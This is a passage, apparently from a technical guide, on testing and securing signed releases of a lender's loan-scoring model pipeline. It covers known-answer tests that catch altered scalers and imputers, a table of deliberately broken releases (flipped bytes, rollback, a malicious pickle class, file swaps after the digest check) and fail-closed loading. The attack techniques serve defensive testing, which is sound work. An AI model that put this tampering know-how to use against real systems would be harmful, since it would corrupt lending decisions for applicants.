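| A | 40,000 | 0.45 | −2.75 | 0.25 | −2.75 |
| B | 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 70,000 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 30,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 90,000 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The altered scaler fails on every row. The altered imputer passes on every row, because none of the five applicants has a missing value.

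Leaving C's debt ratio blank fixes this. The genuine imputer fills in 0.30, so the expected score is still 1.00. The altered imputer fills in 0.10, which gives *z*(debt ratio) = −2 and a score of 1 + 3 = 4.00, so the test fails. The lender should also leave B's income blank to test the other fill value. The genuine imputer fills in 50,000, so B's expected score doesn't change either.

These five rows are enough to test this small pipeline. For complete records, the score has the form *a* × income + *b* × debt ratio + *c*. The three complete rows, A, D and E, don't lie on a straight line, so they determine *a*, *b* and *c*. Row C then determines the fill value for the debt ratio, and row B determines the one for income. If the code is genuine and the five scores match, every other applicant's score must be right, apart from rounding.

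Larger pipelines need more test rows. An encoder needs one for each category and one for an unseen category. No small test can cover a model with thousands of decision-tree branches, because an attacker can alter a branch that no test row reaches.

The test should compare scores, not just decisions. Changing the debt mean from 0.30 to 0.314 raises every score by 0.21 but changes none of the five decisions, so a test that compared only approvals and rejections would pass. A test that compared scores with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would fail.

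A separate job should compute the test's expected answers from the training table. They must not come from the saved artifacts being tested, because if the training job uses an altered scaler to calculate them, that scaler will pass the test. The release can then include the answers among its signed files. Even when the digests match, the test can catch a scaler that someone altered before signing, or a library version on the server that calculates differently.

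### Breaking a release on purpose

The lender should also test the loading routine itself, before first use and after every change to the loader, its libraries or the policy. It needs a test environment with its own signing key, because some of the bad releases must have valid signatures. Each test starts from a genuine release and changes one thing:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | The release loads and the known answers match |
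| One byte flipped in the scaler | Refused, because the digest differs |
| An extra file, `scaler.pkl` | Refused, because the manifest doesn't list it |
| Signature missing | Refused before the server downloads any artifacts |
| Valid signature from an unapproved signer | Refused, because the policy doesn't include the key |
| Scaler from version 11 in version 12 | Refused, because the digest differs |
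| All of version 11 restored, with its own signature | Refused, because the version is below the minimum |
| Correctly signed pickle that names an unlisted class, which prints a line when it runs | Refused during loading, and the line never appears |
| Scaler replaced after the digest check | The release loads with the values the server checked, and the replacement has no effect |
| Key-management service unreachable | Servers start normally, but the release job can't sign anything new |

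A test with a bad release passes only if the server refuses it and records the expected reason. If the test key has expired, the server will refuse every bad release, even if its checks for extra files and unlisted classes don't work.

The restored release needs its own test because a verifier can appear to check freshness without doing so. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes (2026)* found this flaw in software that verifies signed reports about a device's state. The software created a new random number for each session and included it in its answer, but never compared it with the number in the device's report. As a result, an old report passed if its signature and digest were still valid.

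The test that replaces a file can make a flawed loader look safe if the timing is wrong. The digest check catches a replacement made too early, and a replacement made too late has no effect because the server has already loaded the genuine file. Naeem and Henry ran into this problem with two programs that checked only whether an attack had worked. In 800 trials, the programs reported a vulnerable version as fixed because the attacker's change hadn't taken effect in time.

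They solved this by pausing the program between the check and the use until the change was complete. The attack on runc then succeeded in 100 of 100 runs. The lender's test can do the same by calling `read_checked`, replacing the file, and only then continuing to load.

### When a check fails

A server *fails closed* if it refuses a release whenever a check fails or can't finish. This is the right rule for loading files, and the lender can keep making loan decisions if the server loads the new release beside the current one and switches only after every check has passed. Android protects its working system similarly, by writing an update to an inactive part of the storage.

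A server loses its current release from memory when it restarts, so it should keep a local copy of the last release that passed, with its manifest, statement and signature. It can then start even when the artifact store is unreachable. It must run the whole routine on the local copy at each start rather than rely on a saved record that the copy passed, because whoever altered the files could have written that record too.

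If the lender's servers keep the old release whenever a new one fails its checks, an attacker who can corrupt one byte of every new release can keep the lender on an old one with a known mistake. This is similar to what The Update Framework (TUF) calls an *indefinite freeze attack*, in which the attacker keeps sending the same outdated information. An early TUF specification accepts that an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and aims to make sure that somebody notices. The servers should therefore raise an alarm the first time they refuse a release. The expiry date in the signed statement limits how long they can keep using the old one.

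An offline check can also rely on an outdated policy. *Half-Moon Cookie (2026)*, which deals with blocklists of malicious files, points out that a signature can still verify after the blocklist has changed. It therefore has the recipient contact the service before each use of a file. For the lender, this would restore the dependence on an outside service that offline signatures avoid. A reasonable compromise is to let servers use a saved copy of the policy for up to 24 hours. A server might then accept a withdrawn release for up to a day, but a short outage wouldn't stop it from starting.

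If neither the new release nor the saved one passes the checks, the server should not make loan decisions. The lender can hold the applications or send them to employees until someone fixes the problem. The lender should prepare for this so that nobody is tempted to switch off the checks.
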